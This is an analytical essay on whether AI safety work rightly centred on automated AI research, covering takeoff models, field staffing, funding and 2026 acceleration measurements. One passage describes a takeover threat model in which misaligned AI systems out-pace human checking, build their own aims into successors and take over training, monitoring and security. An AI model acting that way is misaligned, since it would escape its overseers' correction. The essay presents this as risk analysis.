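# Was it sound to concentrate AI safety effort on automated AI research, given uncertainty about takeoff?

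## The charge and the terms it uses

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: designing experiments, writing the code for them, running them and interpreting the results. It ranges from a programmer using a coding assistant to full automation, where a laboratory needs no human researchers. Between 2024 and 2026, many people in AI safety, the field that tries to reduce risks from AI, came to base their plans on the expectation that full automation was approaching. Critics say that other dangers received too few resources as a result. The dispute is about how to divide limited money, researcher time, computing power and political attention among dangers whose likelihood nobody knows.

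### How AI research could feed on itself

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of machines designing a better one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lays out the modern version, drawing on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and forecasters. In this scenario, AI systems at first do a small share of the research and raise its pace by perhaps 20%. Better systems then arrive sooner, take on a larger share, and raise the pace to ten times the human pace, then a hundred, then a thousand. A year's research takes about five weeks at ten times the human pace and less than nine hours at a thousand times, by which point the people nominally in charge no longer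 follow what is happening.

Participants disagreed about whether the loop would ever get that far. One obstacle is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process left at their old speed limit how much faster the whole can run. If AI instantly does the work that used to take a share *f* of researchers' time, and people do the rest at their old speed, research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the pace and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, but a thousandfold speedup requires automating 99.9%. A few tasks that are hard to automate, such as thinking up new research programmes or operating data centres, could therefore keep progress manageable. Toner and colleagues describe two other ways the loop could fall short. Even with extensive automation, each round of research might yield too little improvement to drive the next, or researchers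 might keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of work that only people can do.

### Timelines and takeoff

Two terms cause much of the confusion in this debate. "Timelines" are estimates of how long until a stated milestone, such as full automation of AI research. "Takeoff" is the period from that automation to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts between a few months and about two years, while a slow one lasts many years or shows no marked acceleration.

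Timelines and takeoff speed can vary separately. If full automation arrives in 2028 and improvement then slows, timelines were short but takeoff was slow. Timelines would be long and takeoff fast if full automation arrived in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI followed within six months. But there are reasons to expect some link. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which full automation comes by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts slower takeoffs in the later ones. AI can improve its own software more quickly than it can improve or manufacture chips, and companies will probably automate the quicker process first. And if each gain in ability is hard to achieve, both full automation and the progress after it will take longer.

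In a fast takeoff, an AI company's systems might take over the last of its research in January. By the next winter, the company could have gone through several generations of models, each built by the one before, while outsiders saw almost nothing. Toner and colleagues warn of this kind of secret acceleration. Many researchers expect such secrecy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

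Electrification is the usual example of a slow takeoff. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors and dynamos barely showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will transform economies over decades. They expect automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment when a self-improvement loop begins. Most of their argument would hold even if there were such a moment, because they think products, habits and institutions limit AI's effects however quickly the underlying methods improve. A reader could therefore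 accept a fast takeoff inside the laboratories and still expect a slow one in the world. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

### The dangers that compete for effort

The danger most closely tied to a fast takeoff is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes these systems as misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend, and able to overpower humanity. For example, misaligned AI systems doing research might work faster than anyone can check and build their own aims into their successors. By the time a person notices, the successors could be running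 the company's training, monitoring and security. Several participants in the 2025 workshop raised a risk of this kind, which Toner and colleagues call more speculative than the loss of oversight itself.

Misuse is harm from people who deliberately use AI for bad ends, such as a criminal gang that uses it to break into a hospital's computers or a terrorist who uses it to help make a biological weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended targets. Much of the charge depends on another point they make, that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational change that holds back ordinary uses of AI. Misuse can therefore grow quickly even if takeoff is slow.

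Structural risk is harm from how AI changes institutions, work, power and competition, without any one system or user being at fault. Google DeepMind's strategy paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's aims or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. A common example is work, where each employer may adopt AI for sensible reasons while wages and opportunities shrink across a whole economy. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI could together contribute to polarisation and instability. It uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, and accumulative ones, which gradually weaken a society until it can no longer absorb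 a shock.

### What the critics allege

The strongest form of the charge is that people planning AI safety work treated a fast takeoff driven by automated AI research as the main scenario and allocated resources accordingly. Nobody in 2024 or 2025 knew whether such a takeoff would happen, and experts openly disagreed. Defences against misuse and work on structural risks received less than they otherwise would have, although misuse and structural risks matter most if takeoff is slow. On this view, the planners cannot blame bad luck, because they could see that experts disagreed.

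No single text makes this charge in full, so one has to assemble it from several partial statements, most of which criticize something slightly different.

The nearest thing to this charge from inside the field is a worry that the philosopher Toby Ord raised in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Hedging means giving some effort to scenarios other than the one in the plan, so that being wrong does less harm. Ord wants people to hedge against transformative AI coming soon by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least ready if it came early. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little of this, but he sees a risk that professionals who already work on the AI transition have gone past hedging and are "actively betting on it coming early". He adds that he is not sure, because it is hard to know the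 full portfolio of work. One commenter on the paper's forum copy disagreed, arguing that people hedge badly against early arrival because too little work goes into buying time.

Ord's worry is about timelines. A person may bet on early automation and still expect a slow takeoff after it, so his remark supports the charge only to the extent that people who bet on early automation also expect a fast takeoff.

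There is better evidence that automated research had become a central concern. Field and colleagues report that 20 of their 25 interviewees named it among the most severe and urgent AI risks. However, they had invited 182 people, and they found seven of the 25 by searching for papers using terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and ten through referrals and their own contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people already thinking about the subject. The interviewees' views on urgency also don't show how much of the AI safety budget went to this risk.

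Other critics describe how an uncertain scenario can come to dominate a plan. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that people start by assigning some probability to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks, and end by treating it as a given that constrains every other policy choice. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* comes closest to the wording of the charge. It grants that focus has value but calls it counterproductive when it "crowds out complementary research approaches", though it is discussing a focus on human extinction, a much wider subject than automated research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that if regulators overestimate the risk of losing control of AI, they may give less attention to harms that are more immediate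 and easier to measure. It also supports continued research on loss of control.

The critics broadly agree that structural risk has been neglected, but they are much more divided over misuse. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that attention to vivid catastrophes hides harms that build up through daily use, such as flattery by chatbots, manipulation and loss of privacy. Kapoor and Narayanan think society has invested too little in resilience against misuse. But *What We're Missing*, an older forum post on structural risk, counts misuse among the subjects that already get attention. So does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which observes that discussion has centred on a few risks, such as loss of control and bioweapons, and that it would be surprising if an exclusive focus on them were right. It also says that both still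 receive too little attention, which supports increasing total effort as much as dividing it differently.

Defenders of the focus reply that full automation could leave people little time or ability to correct mistakes, and that so few people were preparing for it that each extra person or dollar could do an unusual amount of good. They add that safety work on automated research also protects against other dangers, such as misuse. In their view, faster AI progress would make misuse worse because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues, existing defences may struggle to keep up with newer models.

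### What is in question, and for whom

Three separate questions hide in the charge, and a person can consistently answer yes to any one of them and no to the others.

Whether the focus on automated AI research displaced other work depends on what would have happened without it, which its popularity does not settle. A donor drawn to AI by the prospect of automated research might not have funded biosecurity instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, alongside oversight of automated AI development. This suggests that planners considered more than one scenario, although a list of priorities does not show where the money went.

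Whether the choice was reasonable at the time depends only on what people knew or could have found out then. Toner and colleagues report that optimists and pessimists about fast progress could each explain away evidence against their view, and that new data might not settle the matter in advance. A planner in 2025 therefore had to choose despite a disagreement that more research was unlikely to resolve soon.

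Whether a decision turned out well is a separate question from whether it was reasonable, as an example from Ord shows. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Writing the book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, which may well make it the best thing for him to do. If transformative AI then arrives in the third year, his decision will have been sound despite the bad result. Likewise, a fast takeoff in 2027 would not prove that the safety planners chose well, nor would ten years of slow progress prove that they chose badly. If the planners had called an event nearly impossible and it happened, that would be a reason to re-examine their reasoning, but a single outcome is weak evidence about the judgement of people who admitted to wide uncertainty.

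The answers may also depend on whose choice is being judged, since nobody allocates safety effort for the whole field. AI companies are an odd case for the charge because they are building the thing they are preparing for. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and it needs safety plans for that goal whatever outsiders think of the forecast. Google DeepMind's strategy paper sets structural risks aside, on the grounds that the category is very large and each risk in it often needs its own approach, but keeps misuse as a central concern alongside misalignment. Neither decision looks like it came from a bet on fast takeoff.

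Government institutes focus on different risks. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The charge therefore barely applies to the American institute. Ord has the opposite fear about governments, that ministers who hear experts are uncertain will pick whichever timeline suits them and delay acting.

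The charge best fits philanthropic funders and individual researchers, who face different choices. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed researchers who can start at once do most to prevent takeover by working on the case in which full automation comes by the end of 2027. For funders it favours the 2035 case, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. A commenter on the forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that a movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year may reasonably stake them on one important problem that nobody else handles well, though the commenter wished the movement were big enough to hedge more. That defence works if other groups cover the remaining dangers. It weakens if they follow the same reasoning to the same problem, because individually sensible choices can then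 produce a lopsided overall allocation.

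## Whether the focus took effort from other risks

Work on one risk crowds out work on another if the other would have received more effort without it. If the focus on automated AI research did not do this, critics can still call it unwise, but they can't say it took effort from other risks.

### How one risk could crowd out another

The trade-off is simplest when resources are fixed. If a foundation with $100 million a year for AI risks moves $30 million to automated research, it has $30 million less for everything else. A researcher who spends a year testing whether AI agents sabotage experiments can't spend that year building filters that stop chatbots from helping with bioweapons. Political attention may be even scarcer. A minister might take up one AI bill in a session, and an adviser who uses their only meeting to ask for rules on automated research loses the chance to ask for money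 to secure hospital computers.

When the AI safety field is growing, more people can work on one risk without fewer working on others. Suppose the field grows from 100 workers to 200 while the number working on automated research rises from 20 to 80. The number working on other risks then rises from 80 to 120, although their share of the field falls from 80% to 60%. Neither change shows whether the focus on automated research took effort from other risks, because that depends on how many people would be working on them if the focus had never developed. If 160 people would be, the focus took 40 workers from those risks. But it took none if the 60 people added to automated research came for that work and would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software jobs, because the number working on other risks would still be 120.

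Concern about one risk can also bring resources to others. A donor who starts to worry about AI because of automated research may go on to fund biosecurity, and a fellowship programme with one purpose trains people who later work on something else. In the example, perhaps only 90 people would have worked on other risks without the focus, in which case it added 30.

To show that the focus took effort from other risks, we would have to know what people would have worked on without it, which nobody can observe. A funder's list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would be fairly direct evidence, and so would the career histories of researchers who changed subject. But the public evidence is mostly headcounts, budgets and opinions.

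### How many people work on what

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 on technical work. McAleese guessed the number of full-time workers at each of more than 110 organisations after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published output. Adding up the guesses by category gives the following breakdown for 2025.

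| Area | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | **604** |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (getting useful work from AI that may be trying to subvert its operators) | 11 |
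| Other technical | 49 |
| **Non-technical** | **489** |
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Other non-technical | 26 |

The technical and non-technical parts of the field both grew, but the non-technical part grew faster, from a quarter of the total to about 45%. This would be surprising if the focus on automated research had pulled many people out of policy work. McAleese also found more than 300 researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

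Part of the growth, however, comes from a change of method, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 estimate left out. McAleese's fitted growth rates, about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff, imply roughly 570 workers in 2022, which would mean the field nearly doubled rather than nearly tripled. But those rates assume that every organisation had its 2025 size from its first day, which biases them downward. The 2025 total may also be 50 to 100% too low, according to one commenter, who noticed that McAleese's revisions to earlier years had all gone upward.

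The categories are a bigger obstacle to testing the charge, because none of them corresponds to automated AI research or to misuse. AI control is perhaps the closest to automated research, but McAleese gives each organisation on the technical list only one label. McAleese counts 40 safety staff at Anthropic, all under interpretability, whereas Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams there, including teams for control, safeguards and societal impacts. McAleese's list also leaves out biosecurity and ordinary cybersecurity organisations, so if a researcher left a pandemic-prevention institute to work on AI control, the list would show the gain to AI safety but not the institute's loss.

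Arb Research's review shows how much these totals depend on definitions. It estimates that more than 500 people, mostly on the teams that refine models at AI companies, work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs during training. That group alone would nearly equal McAleese's technical total. The review leaves out misuse, policy and resilience, so it can't be used to compare growth in work on different risks.

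Its figures on company staffing are more useful. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at the company with the lowest share. Most people with the skills for safety work are therefore doing something else. A company could staff a new team on automated research from its product or model-building groups without moving anyone off misuse work.

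### What researchers worry about

Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named automated research among the most urgent AI risks. These researchers could name more than one risk, and someone who thinks a risk is urgent may still leave it to others. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics, and few people in either group decide how a foundation spends its money.

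In 18 of the interviews, Field and colleagues found the view that automated research would amplify other AI risks. Somebody who believes this might respond by strengthening defences against bioweapons. Two structural risks also came up: concentration of power in six interviews, and the fear that people would lose their jobs or become irrelevant in six. Some of the 20 may therefore worry about automated research because of the same dangers that critics say the focus took effort from.

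The exact counts may not be fully reliable, since one author devised the coding scheme alone and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort interviewees' positions on the main questions. The researchers also found that company staff discussed these scenarios regularly, with encouragement from their leaders, while academics had often given the scenarios little thought. If the focus on automated research displaced other work, the effect was probably strongest around the companies and much weaker in universities.

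### What funders disclose

Money for AI safety grew quickly in the period under dispute. Hazell (March 2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that grantmakers were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon pass $1 billion. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), made roughly $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025, and rough estimates put its giving for 2026 at about $1 billion. A foundation whose budget more than doubles in a year can expand work on automated research without cutting other work, though it could also have used the money to expand that other work faster.

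In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba set out a programme for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, in *Resilience in the age of AI*. It covers four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early staff thought AI would benefit society mainly if they solved the technical problem of alignment. The foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". It was completing more than $130 million in grants under the programme, and it runs its work on jobs and the economy separately. Zaremba doesn't say how the money is divided among the four areas, so the list shows the range of work the foundation intends to do but little about how much effort each area gets.

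The foundation's total giving is much larger. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025 and then approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months before December 2026. The billion covers all its programmes, and its website lists life sciences and civil society as priorities alongside AI resilience, so a large part of the money may have nothing to do with AI risk.

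The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so its spending on this scale is evidence against a fixed pool of funding. But the critics object to priorities that planners adopted from 2024 onwards, and the programme began in 2026, too late to help a biosecurity group that failed to find funding in 2024.

OpenAI the company has also put new resources into a misuse risk. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion, through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to helping people defend essential services against cyberattacks. The commitment includes subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, training and technical support, so it is not comparable to $1 billion in grants. Still, in this instance OpenAI's effort on cyber defence grew alongside its effort to build an automated AI researcher by 2028.

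Some funders deliberately narrow their scope. The LessWrong post *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* explains why one grantmaker supports only projects that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, meaning misaligned AI far beyond human ability. Open Philanthropy's 2025 appeal, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, centred on misaligned AI. Misalignment is a wider subject than automated research, but both choices favour work on AI takeover over work on misuse. They would crowd out work on misuse or structural risk only if the same grantmakers would otherwise have funded it and nobody else filled the gap. Other funders have chosen differently. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that planned to give about $100 million in 2026, lists preventing misuse among its AI priorities.

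### The earlier dispute about distraction

In 2023 there was a similar argument over extinction risk and the harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 that March, and in May many leading researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, but few explained how. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar did so in the magazine Noema. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate converges on the same topics.

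A writer replying on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, accepted that attention is limited but questioned which subjects would lose it. The writer suggested that extinction risk might draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, and might also make people more interested in AI's other harms. The writer then looked for signs of distraction in policy, Google searches, social media followings and grants.

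The search analysis used data from January 2022 onwards and was designed to separate the effect of interest in extinction risk from that of general interest in AI. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about AI and copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount. For most topics, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

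Funding and policy showed no clear shift away from other risks either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The author found one piece of evidence for distraction. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction risk, although the organisers said other forums were better suited to discussing current harms.

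This is modest evidence, as the author acknowledged. The statistical model assumes that no hidden influence affects both interest in extinction risk and interest in the other topics, but one widely read news story could easily raise both. The grants are few, and because foundations often take months to decide, any loss of funding might not have appeared by the end of 2023. Still, the reply undermines the claim that concern about extinction caused an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms.

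Its lesson applies only partly to competition between risks within AI safety. Ford and the MacArthur Foundation, the other donor whose grants the author examined, were major supporters of work on present harms, while Open Philanthropy was the main supporter of work on AI takeover, so extra spending on one cause did not reduce the other's budget. Within the safety field, the same foundation may consider proposals on takeover, misuse and governance, and the same engineer may be qualified to work on two of them. A news story can make readers more interested in both biased algorithms and extinction, but an engineer who spends more hours on one risk has fewer left for another.

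### Where skilled people are the limit

Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. They look for founders and propose new projects as well as judging applications, so their interests influence which organisations get started. A grantmaker who spends two months finding someone to start a group on automated AI research has two months less to find someone for biosecurity, even if the foundation has plenty of money for both.

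Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had confirmed by early 2025 that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited its technical grants over the previous year or two. He also said the foundation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This weakens the case that funding work on automated research crowded out other work, because a grant displaces nothing if no good alternative is ready for funding. But Favaloro was speaking only of technical AI safety, and biosecurity or policy groups may have had good proposals ready.

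Whether the focus took researchers from other risks depends largely on whether their skills suit work on more than one risk. An engineer who builds systems to monitor AI agents could probably also build safeguards against misuse or test how well models hack, so the focus may well have taken such engineers from other work. It is much less likely to have taken virologists or labour economists, who would need years of retraining to do research on AI agents.

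McAleese's figures give a rough idea of how many researchers other risks could have lost. If all 11 people listed under AI control would otherwise have worked on misuse or structural risks, the focus took about 1% of the 2025 safety workforce away from those risks. The loss reaches a fifth only if everybody in interpretability and evaluations would also have chosen misuse or structural risks. That is implausible, because many of them study how models work or whether models deceive people, and would have had reason to do so whatever they expected of automated research. The true figure could be well above 1%, since McAleese's labels don't show the control teams inside AI companies, but it could approach a fifth only if the focus had redirected most technical safety research.

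## How likely a fast takeoff looks on the evidence

Focusing on automated AI research was a better choice the more likely a fast takeoff was, regardless of how many researchers the focus drew in. That likelihood depends on the chance that companies fully automate AI research by some date and the chance that takeoff is fast once they do. Forecasters have published many estimates of the date but very few of the speed afterwards. The evidence on speed comes mostly from economic models and, since 2026, from measurements inside AI companies.

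### When research speeds itself up

Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, and progress slows if the number of researchers stays fixed. If AI systems do the research, each improvement also produces better researchers, and progress speeds up as long as research capacity grows faster than the work needed for the next improvement.

AI research ability doubles faster each time if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and more slowly if it takes more than twice as much. Suppose each doubling takes 1.6 times as much work as the last. AI with twice the ability would do that work in 0.8 times the time, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third 7.7. If the second doubling instead took 2.5 times as much work as the first, it would take 15 months.

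But research capacity may grow less than the AI's ability, because experiments need chips and better software doesn't supply them. If doubling ability multiplies capacity by only 1.5, the break-even figure falls to 1.5, and a figure of 1.6 leads to a slowdown instead of acceleration. The table works through four invented cases. Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Capacity after each doubling, compared with before | First doubling | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
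|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 12 months | 12.8 months | 13.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 33 years |
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 3 months | 2.4 months | 13 months |

Progress accelerates in both the first and last cases, but only the last is a fast takeoff, because the company in that case was already moving four times as quickly when the loop began. A planner could therefore be certain that automated research would accelerate and still expect the change to take more than two years.

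Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a whole economy with two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research raise productivity in another, as when better software helps chip research and better chips help software research, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation matched to past trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth, within six years.

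That result makes an explosion look easier to reach than many people would guess, since the other sectors need so little automation. It doesn't show that takeoff would be fast, because six years is well over two, although AI could far surpass human ability some time before the equations reach infinity. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, so it provides no evidence about when or whether that will happen.

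Two other analyses suggest that such models are too favourable to a fast takeoff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on generation time, the time it takes to build a better AI and put it to work on the next one. In the first case in the table, the twentieth doubling would take about five days, but a company that needs weeks to train and test a new model can't complete a generation that quickly. The paper shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which might be fast enough to worry about.

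The other problem is coordination. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that in standard growth models any number of researchers can work in parallel, and each doubling of their number speeds up research by the same proportion. But some steps in real research have to wait for earlier ones, so a million automated researchers would often be waiting for the same result. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable after automation, though possibly delayed.

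### The objection that ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that all this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He first considers how much growth the hypothesis requires. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim so far outside ordinary experience needs very strong evidence, and that the record of research gives reasons to doubt it.

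He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry added enough labour and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. He also warns against assuming that a growth curve will continue. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 projected it would reach infinity in 2026.

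The chip figures are less damaging to the hypothesis than they look. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 1.14 times as much work as the last, far below the table's break-even figure of two. Chip research slowed relative to effort because better chips did not do chip research themselves, as better AI systems would if AI research were automated. However, nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI software, and chips are only one example.

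Thorstad's stronger point is that the acceleration has to last. A few quick doublings would give a company a large lead, but the acceleration would then end, as it did for population growth. AI would get far beyond human ability within two years only if the loop continued through many doublings, overcoming limits on computing power, data and testing that may appear only along the way.

The AI Futures Project answers a similar argument by asking why any limit should fall near the human level. It sees plenty of room for AI to learn from less experience, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while self-driving cars took over two decades. Its forecasters also say that their forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, because growth can be continuous and still very steep. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know where the limit is, but it gives no positive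 reason to expect fast progress all the way up.

In *State of play of AI progress*, the newsletter Interconnects objected to the scenario *AI 2027*, arguing that complex systems get harder to improve as they advance. It developed the argument in a later piece, *Lossy self-improvement*, which accepts that models will become central to building their successors but predicts that repetition and friction will grow as companies add more agents and computing power. Interconnects and the AI Futures Project differ mainly on how much extra progress comes from extra automated research, and until 2026 hardly anyone outside the companies had data on this.

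### What AI companies measured in 2026

OpenAI has published the most about individual tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how heavily staff used AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), how researchers spent their time, and how much code and how many experiments resulted. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

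Agents needed more human help on longer tasks. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported earlier figures, from September, showing that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents eventually completed. People also still set the research priorities. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built its "automated research intern". Its researchers were by then running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but Jungco (2026) cautions in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this is not the same as 3.1 times the research.

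Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's research was going twice as fast, or soon would be. A project might take a researcher 20 days: eight writing code, six waiting for training runs and six deciding what to try and what the results mean. If an agent cut the coding to one day, the project would take 13 days. Research would then run about one and a half times as fast, even though the agent did the coding eight times as fast. Checking the agent's work would reduce the gain.

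Errors can also accumulate over long projects. An agent that succeeds at 79% of individual tasks would complete eight in a row only about 15% of the time, if failures were independent. A person who notices and corrects each failure can keep the project going, but that person's attention then limits how many projects can run at once.

Task figures can also understate what agents can do. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. When a good result is easy to recognise, a low success rate may hardly matter, because a company can run fifty attempts and keep the best.

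One way around these problems is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had unusual access to do this at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

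*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) shows that the estimated acceleration depends heavily on the method. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of its visit, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace rising further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

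Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and took no payment, which makes its judgement more credible, but nobody else can repeat its assessment.

Even if the estimate is right, people may still be doing much of the research, because by Amdahl's law automating half of the work is enough to double the pace. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the feedback condition holds. A one-time boost could double the pace and leave it steady, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it, and a single year of faster progress looks much the same in both cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement could be less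 than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, which is the point in dispute.

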